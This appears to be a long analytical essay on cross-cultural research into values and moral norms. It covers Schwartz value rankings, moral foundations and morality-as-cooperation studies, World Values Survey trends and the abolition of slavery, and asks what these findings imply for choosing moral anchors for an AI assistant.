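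*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) divides values more finely and ranks the security of society first in China, followed by care for people close to oneself. It suggests that the government's measures during the COVID-19 pandemic may have strengthened national identity. An earlier Chinese study ranked the security of society fourth, so the top rankings differ between studies even within one country.

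### The same value, different acts

Cultures that rank values in the same order may still mean different things by them. Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a given value mattered. More than half of the Brazilians asked about family security mentioned supporting their parents, and nearly two-thirds of those asked about obedience mentioned obeying their parents. In Britain, no example of either value came up that often. The Indian answers were short and hard to interpret. Answers within each country also varied so much that few differences between countries were large.

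In a second study, the researchers gave Brazilian and British students 137 examples and asked which value each one promoted. For 86 of them, students in both countries clearly picked the value the researchers had in mind. So people can usually recognise a value in an example that would not have occurred to them. But 84 percent of the Brazilians thought that living your own life and not following the crowd showed self-discipline, while 83 percent of the British thought it showed freedom. Schwartz's theory puts these two values on opposite sides of the circle. The researchers also cite earlier findings that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less.

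Suppose people in two societies rank benevolence first. In one, Ruth, who is eighty, falls twice in one winter but wants to stay in her own house. Her daughter believes that caring for a mother means respecting her wishes, so she has an alarm installed and visits on Sundays. In the other society, a daughter in the same position brings her mother to live with her despite her mother's protests, because everyone she knows would call it neglect to leave her alone. Each daughter puts her mother's welfare first, but each would think the other had failed her mother. An assistant could not advise either family from this ranking alone. It would also need information about the local norms, how likely another fall was and how much the mother would mind moving.

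### When two high-ranked values conflict

The common order is most useful when values at opposite ends of it conflict. In the 13 national samples, benevolence scored 2.37 points above power, a gap far larger than the usual differences between nations on either value. If a man asks an AI assistant to help him pressure his sick father into signing over the family business so that he can be in charge, the assistant can reasonably expect people almost anywhere to disapprove.

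The gaps between values near the top of the ranking are small. Benevolence scored 0.30 above self-direction in the national samples and 0.01 above it among students, while individual nations' scores on each value typically differed from the average by about 0.27. Self-direction, universalism and security did not differ reliably in the national samples. The assistant therefore cannot use the ranking to decide whether Ruth's safety should outweigh her independence.

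Larger gaps would not settle such cases either, because the scores measure how important people consider each value in general, not how much of one value they would give up for another. Someone who ranks benevolence above self-direction may still think that sparing a friend a small inconvenience does not justify taking away another person's freedom. An assistant would have to weigh how much of each value was at stake, which the survey did not measure.

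Benevolence and universalism can also conflict, although Schwartz places them side by side. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) reports that in the 2016–17 European Social Survey, people who gave more weight to universalism had more favourable attitudes towards immigrants and refugees. Giving more weight to benevolence was not linked to more favourable attitudes, and was sometimes linked to less favourable ones. Suppose a town official asks the assistant whether to give a job to her cousin, who badly needs it, or to a better-qualified stranger. Benevolence favours the cousin, and universalism, which includes equality and social justice, favours the stranger. An assistant that followed the common order would recommend the cousin, but an official who hires on the public's behalf owes the stranger a fair chance.

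## Moral concerns found in every society, and how far they agree

The official choosing between her cousin and a stranger has to decide which choice would be wrong. Surveys of values are of limited help to her because they measure what people find important, not what they condemn. Psychologists and anthropologists have studied moral judgements directly. According to two rival theories, all or nearly all societies share certain moral concerns, and tests in dozens of societies give both theories some support. But people who share a concern often disagree about whom it covers, which makes it less useful as an anchor.

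### A few concerns that cultures build on

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns. According to the theory, people are born ready to acquire each concern, and their culture shapes what they attach it to and how much weight they give it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues give an example from India in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. Brahmins there considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, while most Westerners see nothing wrong with either. Both groups may find some acts defiling, but only the Brahmins have learned to feel this way about a son cutting his hair while in mourning.

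The original list has five concerns: harm (also called care), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some versions add liberty. Harm, fairness and liberty are called individualizing because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are called binding because they hold groups together. To count as a foundation, a concern has to come up often when people judge others, provoke an immediate feeling, show signs of being innate and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. It must also be widespread, but it need not be universal, so the theory could be right even if some societies had almost stopped caring about purity. An anchor has to meet a higher standard, because people will not care about a concern they never acquired, even if they could have acquired it.

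Critics objected that "fairness" covered two different ideas. Suppose Ruth pays two grandsons to clear her garden, and one works for three hours while the other works for one. Equality favours paying them the same, and proportionality favours paying the first boy three times as much. An assistant anchored only to fairness would have no basis for recommending one over the other. Atari and colleagues replaced fairness with these two concerns in a new questionnaire, which they gave to 3,902 people in 19 nations. People who cared more about equality also tended to care slightly more about proportionality, with an average correlation of .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates.

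Respondents rated how well each of 36 statements described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The table paraphrases one statement for each concern.

| Concern | Sample statement | Lowest national average | Highest national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | It hurts to watch someone ignore another person's needs | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | Equal incomes would solve many of society's problems | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
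| Proportionality | Hard workers ought to earn more than others | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Loyalty | Children should learn loyalty to their country | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
| Authority | Obeying one's parents is a virtue | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |
| Purity | Staying a virgin until marriage is admirable | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |

Care had the highest or second-highest average in 17 of the 19 nations. These rankings do not show that people put care first, because it is easier to agree that compassion is good than that everyone should have the same income. The differences between nations are more informative. Leaving out Japan, the national averages span 0.76 points for care and 1.68 points for purity. Purity also varied with religion, averaging 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion.

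### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

Japan had the lowest average for every concern except purity. Japanese people may be less concerned about these matters, or they may just avoid the top of rating scales. Before comparing countries, researchers therefore test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. They model each answer as

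answer = intercept + loading × strength of the concern + error

The loading is how much the expected answer rises with each one-point increase in the concern, and the intercept is the expected answer when the concern is zero. One purity statement in the new questionnaire compares the human body to a temple. Suppose its loading is 0.8 in two countries, but its intercept is 1.0 in the first and 1.6 in the second, where people know the phrase from sermons. People whose concern for purity is 3 would then give an average answer of 3.4 in the first country and 4.0 in the second. Anyone comparing the raw answers could mistake this familiarity with the phrase for a stronger concern for purity.

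Researchers check three things in order. First, the same statements must group together in every country, or the questionnaire is not measuring the same concerns. Second, if the loadings also match, researchers can compare how a concern relates to other things, such as voting. Third, if the intercepts match too, they can compare countries' averages. Even then, the test cannot settle the question about Japan, because if people there habitually rate every statement about care half a point lower, their ratings will appear in the model as weaker concern.

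The original questionnaire often failed when tested across countries. Atari and colleagues cite a test of its short form on students in 27 countries, which found too little invariance to justify comparing the countries. In all nine countries where the researchers first fitted the five-concern model, at least two of the concerns had an estimated correlation above 1. This is impossible, and usually means that the model separates concerns that are not distinct in people's answers. However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for the five concerns across 30 societies. It compared Western, industrialised and rich societies with all the others. Atari and colleagues object to this two-way division, which could hide large differences among the non-Western societies.

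The new questionnaire did better. Its six concerns fitted the answers in all 19 nations, and hardly any loadings differed. The usual limit for the share of intercepts that differ is 25 percent. The share was 5 percent for care, 11 percent for proportionality, 17 percent for authority, 22 percent for equality and just under 25 percent for loyalty. It was 40 percent for purity, where the statement about the temple was the worst. Purity, the concern on which nations appear to differ most, is therefore also the one for which their averages are least comparable.

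Some of this success comes from how the researchers chose the statements. They started with 116 and kept 36, dropping many that did not fit with the rest, and they made the final cuts using the answers from the same 19 nations. They showed that it is possible to write questions about care that work in many countries, but moral questions in general may not work as well.

A concern may fail the test in a country where people do hold it, because the sample was small or the translation was bad. When Atari and two co-authors adapted the original questionnaire for Iran, they had trouble translating a statement about acts that are "unnatural". Even a concern that passes may not be innate, because people in 19 nations could have learned similar ideas from similar schools, religions and laws. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports the researchers' caution that everyone in the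 sample was educated enough to complete a survey online.

The division into individualizing and binding concerns is much less widespread than the concerns themselves. In American data, care and equality form one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality form another. Atari and colleagues found two clusters in only three of the 19 nations (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), and in Peru equality was grouped with purity. In the other 16, all six concerns formed a single cluster. An assistant trained mostly on American political arguments might treat compassion and respect for authority as rival outlooks, which would be a mistake in most of these countries.

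### Morality as cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In many of these situations everyone can gain, but only if people cooperate. The paper argues that morality is a collection of solutions to such problems, and predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Bravery and respect for superiors are on the list because both sides lose less when one shows its strength and the other gives way than when they fight.

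They tested this on ethnographies, anthropologists' written accounts of a people's way of life, covering 60 societies from around the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

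In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the analysis to 256 societies. They listed words for each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs. They then used the paragraphs that people had already coded to turn the word counts into predictions.

| Behaviour that people approve of | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, by computer | 196 others, by computer |
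|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Being brave (by computer: or generous) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The hand-coded figures are probably too low. The ethnographers were not looking for these seven behaviours, and Curry and colleagues found more of them in societies with more written material. The computer's figures are mostly too high. In a test on 2,436 hand-coded paragraphs, the program flagged 579 as being about family morality, but the human coders had marked only 110 of those. The program was right about 80 percent of the time, but answering "no" every time would have been right 94 percent of the time, because only 138 of the paragraphs were about family morality.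 Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overestimates by about as much in the new societies as in the old ones, and conclude that the seven behaviours are about equally common in both.

Human coders disagreed too. After two of the researchers had coded the paragraphs, a third person who did not know the hypothesis coded those that they had found relevant. On fairness, the two sets of codes agreed for 87 percent of the paragraphs, but mainly because both left most paragraphs unmarked. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

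kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would have produced agreement on about 85 percent, so kappa is (.870 − .849) ÷ (1 − .849), or .14. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For all seven behaviours together, kappa was .58. The third coder had counted any sharing as fairness, whereas the researchers counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed.

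The coding rules also made positive results more likely. A paragraph that only mentioned "property rights" counted as approval of them. Equal division and division according to effort both counted as fairness, so the results cannot show which of Ruth's two ways of paying her grandsons a society would prefer. In a comment published with the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought a proportional split was fairer, and the other preferred an equal one.

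The town official needs to know which of these values comes first in a conflict, but Curry and colleagues could not measure that or how strongly people held them. Their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

The two theories also disagree about which moral concerns are basic. Morality as cooperation has no separate place for care or purity, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises it for neglecting disgust. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another published comment, points out that people everywhere moralise sex, which often has little to do with cooperation. He also suspects that punching someone in the face would count as a serious wrong in any community. Curry and colleagues reply that people condemn harm when it damages cooperation, approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and may regard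 it as neutral in conflicts between groups. If they are right, "do not harm people" is not a universal rule in the form that designers of an AI system would probably want.

Bloom also asks what evidence would refute the theory. Alfano and colleagues found an ethnography reporting that the !Kung San of southern Africa place no value on fighting and admire healers instead. The researchers also found several peoples who admire a daring thief. They interpret such cases as one form of cooperation competing with another. That may be correct, but if every exception can be explained this way, it is hard to see what would count against the claim that all societies share the seven values.

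### One dilemma in 45 countries

Another approach is to ask people in many countries to judge the same case. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated an American experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped as Eastern, Southern and Western. A runaway trolley is about to kill several workers. In one version, someone can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. In others, the person can save them by using a switch.

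People in Eastern, Southern and Western countries all found it less acceptable to sacrifice someone to save others when doing so took physical force. On a nine-point scale, the difference was 0.85 points in the Eastern countries, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. All three groups also objected more when the death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect.

The original experiment had found that force matters more when the death is intended. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence of this in the Western countries, but their main results for the Eastern and Southern countries were inconclusive, so they are not evidence of a cultural difference. The researchers had excluded 81 percent of participants, often because people already knew the dilemma or had failed attention checks. That left 323 people in the East and 690 in the South for this test, when the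 plan was 1,800 in each. Force and intention each had an effect in all three groups of countries, even when the analysis included everyone. But most participants were young, educated and online, and none came from small hunter-gatherer societies.

People in these countries tended to judge killing a man with one's hands more harshly than killing him for the same reason with a switch, but they did not necessarily agree on whether to sacrifice him. It is also doubtful that this shared tendency should be built into an AI system, because it is hard to explain why using one's hands should be worse.

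### Whom a concern covers

Most of this evidence concerns what people care about and gives little information about whose suffering, property or safety they have in mind. The questionnaire's statements about care refer to "people" who have suffered, and a respondent may be thinking of her family, her neighbours or the whole world. Curry and colleagues' coding rules for property required only that people should not steal "from your group at least". Their examples of moral behaviour included avenging a relative and going to war to defend one's group. A society could therefore approve of all seven kinds of cooperation and still raid its neighbours. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of the Bedouin in which taking an enemy's cattle is a source of pride and does not count as robbery.

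The scope of moral concern varies across the societies where researchers have measured it. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier review of ethnographies in which loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society in only 60 of 84. Scope also seems to have widened over time. Kirkland (2022) describes the view that hunter-gatherers cared only for their kin and tribe and fought outsiders brutally, and that people extended their allegiances further once they took up farming. Nobody can survey prehistoric people, so it is uncertain how narrow their concern was.

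Trade may be one reason people extend moral concern beyond their own group. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist moral values, trust and helpful behaviour were more prominent in the stories of groups that used money and traded with other communities. Enke also compared neighbouring groups and offered tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference. If so, the scope of people's moral concern depends partly on how they make a living, and could change again as their livelihoods change.

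An anchor that specifies a moral concern but not whom it covers can therefore fail badly. Suppose engineers in 1950 had told their AI assistant to prevent harm to people, but had let its users decide which people mattered. A user asks for help writing a letter to get a gay colleague dismissed from a government job. If the assistant adopts the user's view of who matters, it would give no weight to the colleague's loss and would help ruin him while still following its instruction to prevent harm.

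The engineers could instead have also fixed part of the scope, so that serious harm to any human being counted. The assistant would then have to consider the colleague's loss, and Frank would need to show that the colleague was a danger to someone, which is a factual claim that evidence could refute. This would have been a much better anchor, but societies agree far more about the concern than about its scope, so the engineers could not have defended it by appealing to universal agreement. They would have needed a moral argument for including everyone, and some of their customers would have rejected it.

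A duty not to harm can cover more people than a duty to help. This is one reply to the objection that, because people everywhere favour their own families, an assistant that gave moral weight to everyone would have to stop them. The assistant could help a woman find a good school for her granddaughter without doing the same for every other child in town. It would have to refuse only if she asked it to forge a document that took a school place from another child.

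Deciding where the scope should end is harder. If the engineers had limited it to human beings, the assistant could never have given weight to the suffering of animals, which many people now think matters. Fixing a minimum would be safer, so that no human being could lose protection from serious harm but later users could extend that protection to others. But an assistant that treated the pain of animals as serious harm might have to refuse to help a pig farmer run his business. Even if the farmer and his vegetarian daughter both care about suffering, that agreement would not settle whether the assistant should refuse.

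## How moral norms have changed, and what drives the change

Generations can share a concern for harm and fairness but disagree about particular acts. Since the early 1980s, people in much of the world have become more accepting of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Acceptance has grown most in rich Western countries, so countries now disagree about these acts more than they used to. Some researchers attribute the change to growing security and wealth, others to the greater persuasive power of certain kinds of argument. Both explanations fit much of the evidence since 1981, but they fit less well with the longer history of slavery, in which norms sometimes moved backwards.

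### Where countries have grown apart

The World Values Survey has polled national samples of adults repeatedly since 1981. Talhelm (2026) discusses an analysis of 40 of the survey's questions in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. The answers are called values in the analysis, but many are norms, because they concern whether acts such as divorce, abortion and suicide can be justified. Other questions are about which qualities children should learn.

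The analysis took each country's average answer to a question and calculated how widely these averages varied between countries. The variation grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141 percent for whether homosexuality can be justified, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for whether children should learn obedience. Across all 40 questions the average growth was small, about 0.004 per survey round on a scale from 0 to 1. (Talhelm puts the overall rise at 28 percent, apparently misreading a median correlation of .28 between time and variation.)

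Australia and Pakistan show how two countries can move apart. The table compares the first and last time the survey reached each of them.

| | Australia, first | Australia, last | Pakistan, first | Pakistan, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say children should learn obedience | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce can be justified (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Australians and Pakistanis started with similar views on obedience and moved in opposite directions. They already differed on divorce, and Australians changed their views much more than Pakistanis did. The pattern for divorce is closer to what happened worldwide. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average views became more permissive in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

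The divergence also appeared among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds of the survey, and among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so the addition of new countries over the years doesn't fully explain it. The 33 countries grew apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no clear change after that, so the divergence seems to have slowed. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The statistical effect of geographic closeness on the similarity of two countries' values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh.

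Not every comparison finds divergence. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* used the same survey to compare 18 countries in the 1990s and the early 2010s, and found that parents' wishes for their children had converged. The result clearly depends on which countries, dates and questions are chosen, so an assistant's designers should not assume that the world will eventually agree with Australia, or that it will keep drifting apart.

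Countries' values, like people's, can change a good deal while their positions relative to one another stay much the same. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable since the early 1980s, even as populations have become more secular and put more weight on individual choice. Because the map uses only two broad dimensions, it can miss countries moving closer together or further apart on a single question, such as divorce.

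Values also change much faster in some countries than in others. *Cultural Churn* measured how far each country's whole set of survey answers shifted between rounds in 71 countries from 1989 to 2022. In some countries, the shift over several years was as large as the difference between two nations. *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* gives average scores of .004 for Canada, .014 for the United States, .048 for Pakistan and .075 for Egypt. The Canadian score covers only one interval between rounds, so the exact ratio between countries means little. But countries that developed faster tended to change more, and an assistant used in those countries would need to check its picture of local values more often.

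### Security, wealth and self-expression

The best-known explanation comes from Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey. In *Cultural Evolution*, he argues that people who grow up unsure of surviving put economic and physical safety first, follow strong leaders and distrust outsiders. After the Second World War, many people in rich countries grew up taking survival for granted, and they gave more weight to what he calls self-expression, which includes freedom to choose how to live, equality between men and women, and tolerance of gay people and foreigners.

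In this account, norms about homosexuality changed slowly at first, mainly through younger generations replacing older ones. Change sped up once tolerance seemed to be the dominant view in rich countries, because people who wanted to fit in began to support what they had opposed.

The political scientist Christian Welzel sets out a related theory in *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation*. He argues that the process starts when technology gives ordinary people more resources. Freedom then becomes more useful to them, so they value it more and demand rights that guarantee it. Welzel calls the resulting emphasis on free choice and equal opportunities "emancipative values."

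Several findings fit these theories. From 1981 to 2022, wealth was consistently the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values. Values also moved backwards in some places where life got harder. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that people in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, where opportunities had improved least, became less secular, while people in Spain, Ireland and Norway became much more so. Inglehart explains the recent rise of authoritarian and anti-immigrant parties in rich countries as a reaction to declining security, which he attributes to growing inequality rather than poverty. If insecurity can mean either hunger or inequality in a rich country, the theory fits more outcomes and is harder to refute.

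Other findings fit Inglehart's theory badly. Hong Kong and Canada both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Over roughly those years, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Inglehart would predict, yet the gap between them grew by half. Richer countries in Europe had values that differed more from the world's typical values, but there was no clear link between wealth and this difference in Asia and Africa.

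Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the means to act on values they already had. For example, the share of people in Hong Kong who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent, while in Canada it fell from 53 to 47 percent. The shares moved in opposite directions, but the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 5, so this is an odd example of cultures becoming more different. Talhelm's other main evidence comes from China, where provinces with a history of rice farming tend to have more three-generation households and fewer divorces. The correlation between rice farming and such signs of collectivism rose from .18 in 1982 to .38 in 2020, as the country grew far richer. But mainland China has only 31 provincial-level regions, so this rise could easily be chance.

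Researchers also disagree about whether wealth comes before changes in values. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes the alternative, that economies could not develop until reason and humanism had displaced strong religious customs and hostility to outsiders. In *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018) used survey answers from people born in different decades to reconstruct a hundred years of change. They found that secularization generally came before economic growth, and that tolerance for individual rights predicted growth even better. This method assumes that older people's answers still reflect the period they grew up in, so the reconstructed dates will be wrong if people's views shift as they age or with the times.

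### How arguments could move a whole society

Neither theory explains why acceptance of homosexuality has risen so much faster than acceptance of abortion. Moral argument theory is an attempt to explain such differences without any change in wealth, technology or people's basic concerns. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the distinction between individualizing concerns (harm, fairness and liberty) and binding concerns (loyalty, authority and purity). Arguments based on individualizing concerns appeal to most people, while those based on binding concerns appeal mainly to people classed in the theory as moral conservatives, and much less to moral liberals.

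On most issues, one side has what the theory calls an argument advantage, because it can make better use of individualizing arguments. On gay marriage, supporters have this advantage. They mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority. Liberals find arguments from fairness and liberty more persuasive, so those who hear both sides will change their minds towards acceptance more often than away from it. Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, but as more liberals accept gay marriage, conservatives hear more arguments for it, and some change their minds too.

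The theory's mathematical model divides the population into a share q of liberals and a share 1 − q of conservatives. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the opinion with the advantage, and c the share of conservatives who do. The share of the whole population holding it is then

p = q × l + (1 − q) × c

At each step, a person may hear an argument for someone else's opinion and may be persuaded by it. Let r be the chance of hearing an argument multiplied by the chance that it persuades. Liberals are less likely to abandon the advantaged opinion than to adopt it, and the size of that difference is a, which lies between 0 and 1. The two groups then change as follows:

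l(t + 1) − l(t) = r × [(1 − l) × p − (1 − a) × l × (1 − p)]

c(t + 1) − c(t) = r × [(1 − c) × p − c × (1 − p)] = r × q × (l − c)

In each equation, the first product inside the brackets represents people who adopt the opinion, and the second represents people who give it up.

Suppose half the population is liberal, a is 0.5, r is 0.1, and half of each group accepts gay marriage. Among liberals, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, switch to acceptance and half as many, 1.25 percent, switch away, so liberal support rises to 51.25 percent. Among conservatives, 2.5 percent switch each way, so their support stays at 50 percent. At the next step, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for acceptance than against it, so their support rises to 50.06 percent, while liberal support reaches about 52.45 percent.

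Combining the two equations, weighted by the size of each group, gives the change in the whole population:

p(t + 1) − p(t) = r × q × a × l × (1 − p)

None of these terms can be negative, so total support for the advantaged opinion never falls. The model can explain both slow and fast change, but it cannot produce a reversal unless the arguments change. It also implies that unpopular opinions spread slowly at first, because few people argue for them. With the same settings, support in the whole population grows by 0.625 percentage points in one step if it starts at 50 percent, but by only 0.025 points if it starts at 1 percent.

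The model also predicts that societies can diverge for a time. If support starts at 50 percent in both, it grows twice as fast in a society that is two-thirds liberal as in one that is one-third liberal. The gap should close again as both approach full agreement. The World Values Survey data fit the predicted divergence better than the predicted convergence, because divergence has slowed but has not clearly reversed. Pakistan's growing emphasis on obedience also does not fit the predicted convergence, because it is not a move towards the Australian view, even a slow one.

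### Testing the theory on 33 issues

Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues. They calculated an opinion's advantage as its average rating for harm, fairness and liberty arguments minus the opposite opinion's average. American and Greek ratings agreed almost perfectly (.96, where 1 means identical), as did those of older and younger people (.97).

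The researchers compared these advantages with trends since the 1980s in surveys from 94 societies, although no issue had data from all 94. The table shows eight of the issues. Change is in log odds per decade, and a positive number means the opinion became more common. A change of 0.64 nearly doubles the ratio of people who hold an opinion to people who do not, which would raise acceptance from 30 to about 45 percent in ten years.

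| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 0.14 |
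| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

Across all 33 issues, argument advantage correlated with change at .63. In the tests the researchers specified in advance, the correlation was .87 for ten issues in 50 societies and .54 for 15 issues in 14 societies. These tests left out societies that strongly restrict free speech, where people may rarely hear one side's arguments. Opinions with better binding arguments tended to lose support (a correlation of −.65). Norms also moved faster in the predicted direction in societies where people relied more on individualizing concerns, although the evidence was weaker.

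A correlation of .63 leaves about 60 percent of the variation between issues unexplained. The opinion with the advantage gained support on 19 of the 33 issues and lost support on 11. On the other three, opinion did not move or neither side had an advantage. The theory did best where the advantage was large. Of the 16 issues where one side's advantage was above 0.3, 13 moved as predicted. But 11 of those 13 concern sex, marriage or gender roles, and several are nearly the same question from different surveys. The theory has therefore passed fewer independent tests than the number of issues suggests, and is a good guide mainly to sexual and family norms.

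The model's clearest failure is on immigrants' rights. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people became more worried about the social and economic effects of immigration as the number of migrants grew, and the model does not account for such changes in circumstances. Acceptance of beating children also rose in data from 35 countries, which is evidence against expecting norms to become steadily kinder.

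Some direct evidence supports the theory's assumption about how arguments work. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Individualizing arguments could sway everyone, while binding arguments could sway conservatives. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling describes this as a tilt in the debate itself. The experiment shows that arguments can sway people in a single session, but not that they caused changes over decades.

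People may also choose their arguments to suit opinions they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes American research by Morgenroth and colleagues, which found that people often use claims about harm tactically in disputes over women's bodily autonomy. Strimling and colleagues also measured argument advantages only recently, after most of the change had happened. Acceptance of homosexuality may now seem to have the better fairness arguments partly because it has been gaining support for forty years.

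### Small changes in everyday manners

Contested issues may exaggerate moral change, because surveys ask about them when people disagree. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveys 25,422 people in 90 societies about ordinary behaviour, such as singing on a bus or laughing in a library. For 26 of these societies, it compares the answers with a survey from 2000–2003.

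Most norms hardly changed between the two surveys. On a six-point scale, crying became more acceptable by 0.56 points and listening to music on headphones by 0.48, while flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31. The changes were small but consistent, and crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 27, and two surveys cannot show whether the change was gradual.

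Eriksson and colleagues correctly predicted that norms would become more permissive overall but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. They also expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, because they assumed that concern for purity was declining, but norms against vulgarity became stricter. The researchers suggest that people may now judge vulgarity as a way of harming or offending others. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If "harm" can include any offence, a growing concern for harm could explain a norm becoming either stricter or more permissive.

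### The abolition of slavery

Forty years is a short period from which to predict the next hundred. The current direction of change may also be recent. Welzel argues in *Freedom Rising* that freedom gave way to growing oppression after states emerged, and that this trend reversed only recently. The abolition of slavery is a good test of the longer pattern because it was a large, well-documented change that began before the economic security on which Inglehart's theory relies.

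Arguments against slavery are much older than abolition. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned owning people, but slavery survived for many centuries. It had largely disappeared from England by about 1200, but the norm that seemed settled there did not protect people elsewhere. English merchants later joined a transatlantic trade that carried some twelve million Africans into slavery.

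In Britain, change then came quickly. A small committee began a national campaign in 1787, and in 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. Campaigners described the cruelty of the slave ships and argued that Africans were fellow human beings with a right to freedom. Their opponents appealed to scripture, social order and the rights of property. These arguments fit moral argument theory fairly well, and so does the timing, since the theory predicts that unpopular opinions spread slowly at first.

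The fit is imperfect because the arguments did not divide neatly between the two sides. Many abolitionists also called slavery a sin against God, which is a binding argument, and defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were better cared for than factory workers, which is an argument about harm. Inglehart's theory fits less well, because British life expectancy around 1800 was about forty and most petition signers had little of the security that, in his theory, makes people tolerant.

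Persuasion was also only part of how slavery ended. People enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and won their freedom by fighting. Slavery in the United States ended after a civil war. Even when Parliament abolished slavery by law, it paid British slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. A model of people exchanging arguments leaves out armies and money, and enslaved people have no larger part in its debate than anyone else.

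Reversals are the hardest thing for the theory to explain. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Virginia made it easier for owners to free enslaved people in 1782, but in 1806 it required anyone newly freed to leave the state within a year. Many American politicians of the founding generation called slavery an evil that they could not yet end, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". After abolition, Southern states leased out convicts, most of them Black, for forced labour. In the 1940s Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work.

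The model partly explains what happened in the American South. In 1835 a crowd in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and several states made it a crime to circulate such pamphlets. If people never hear the arguments against their opinion, r is close to zero and opinion stops moving. But the model doesn't explain why Southern opinion became more favourable to slavery. Cotton had made slavery far more profitable, and owners had strong reasons to want a better justification for it.

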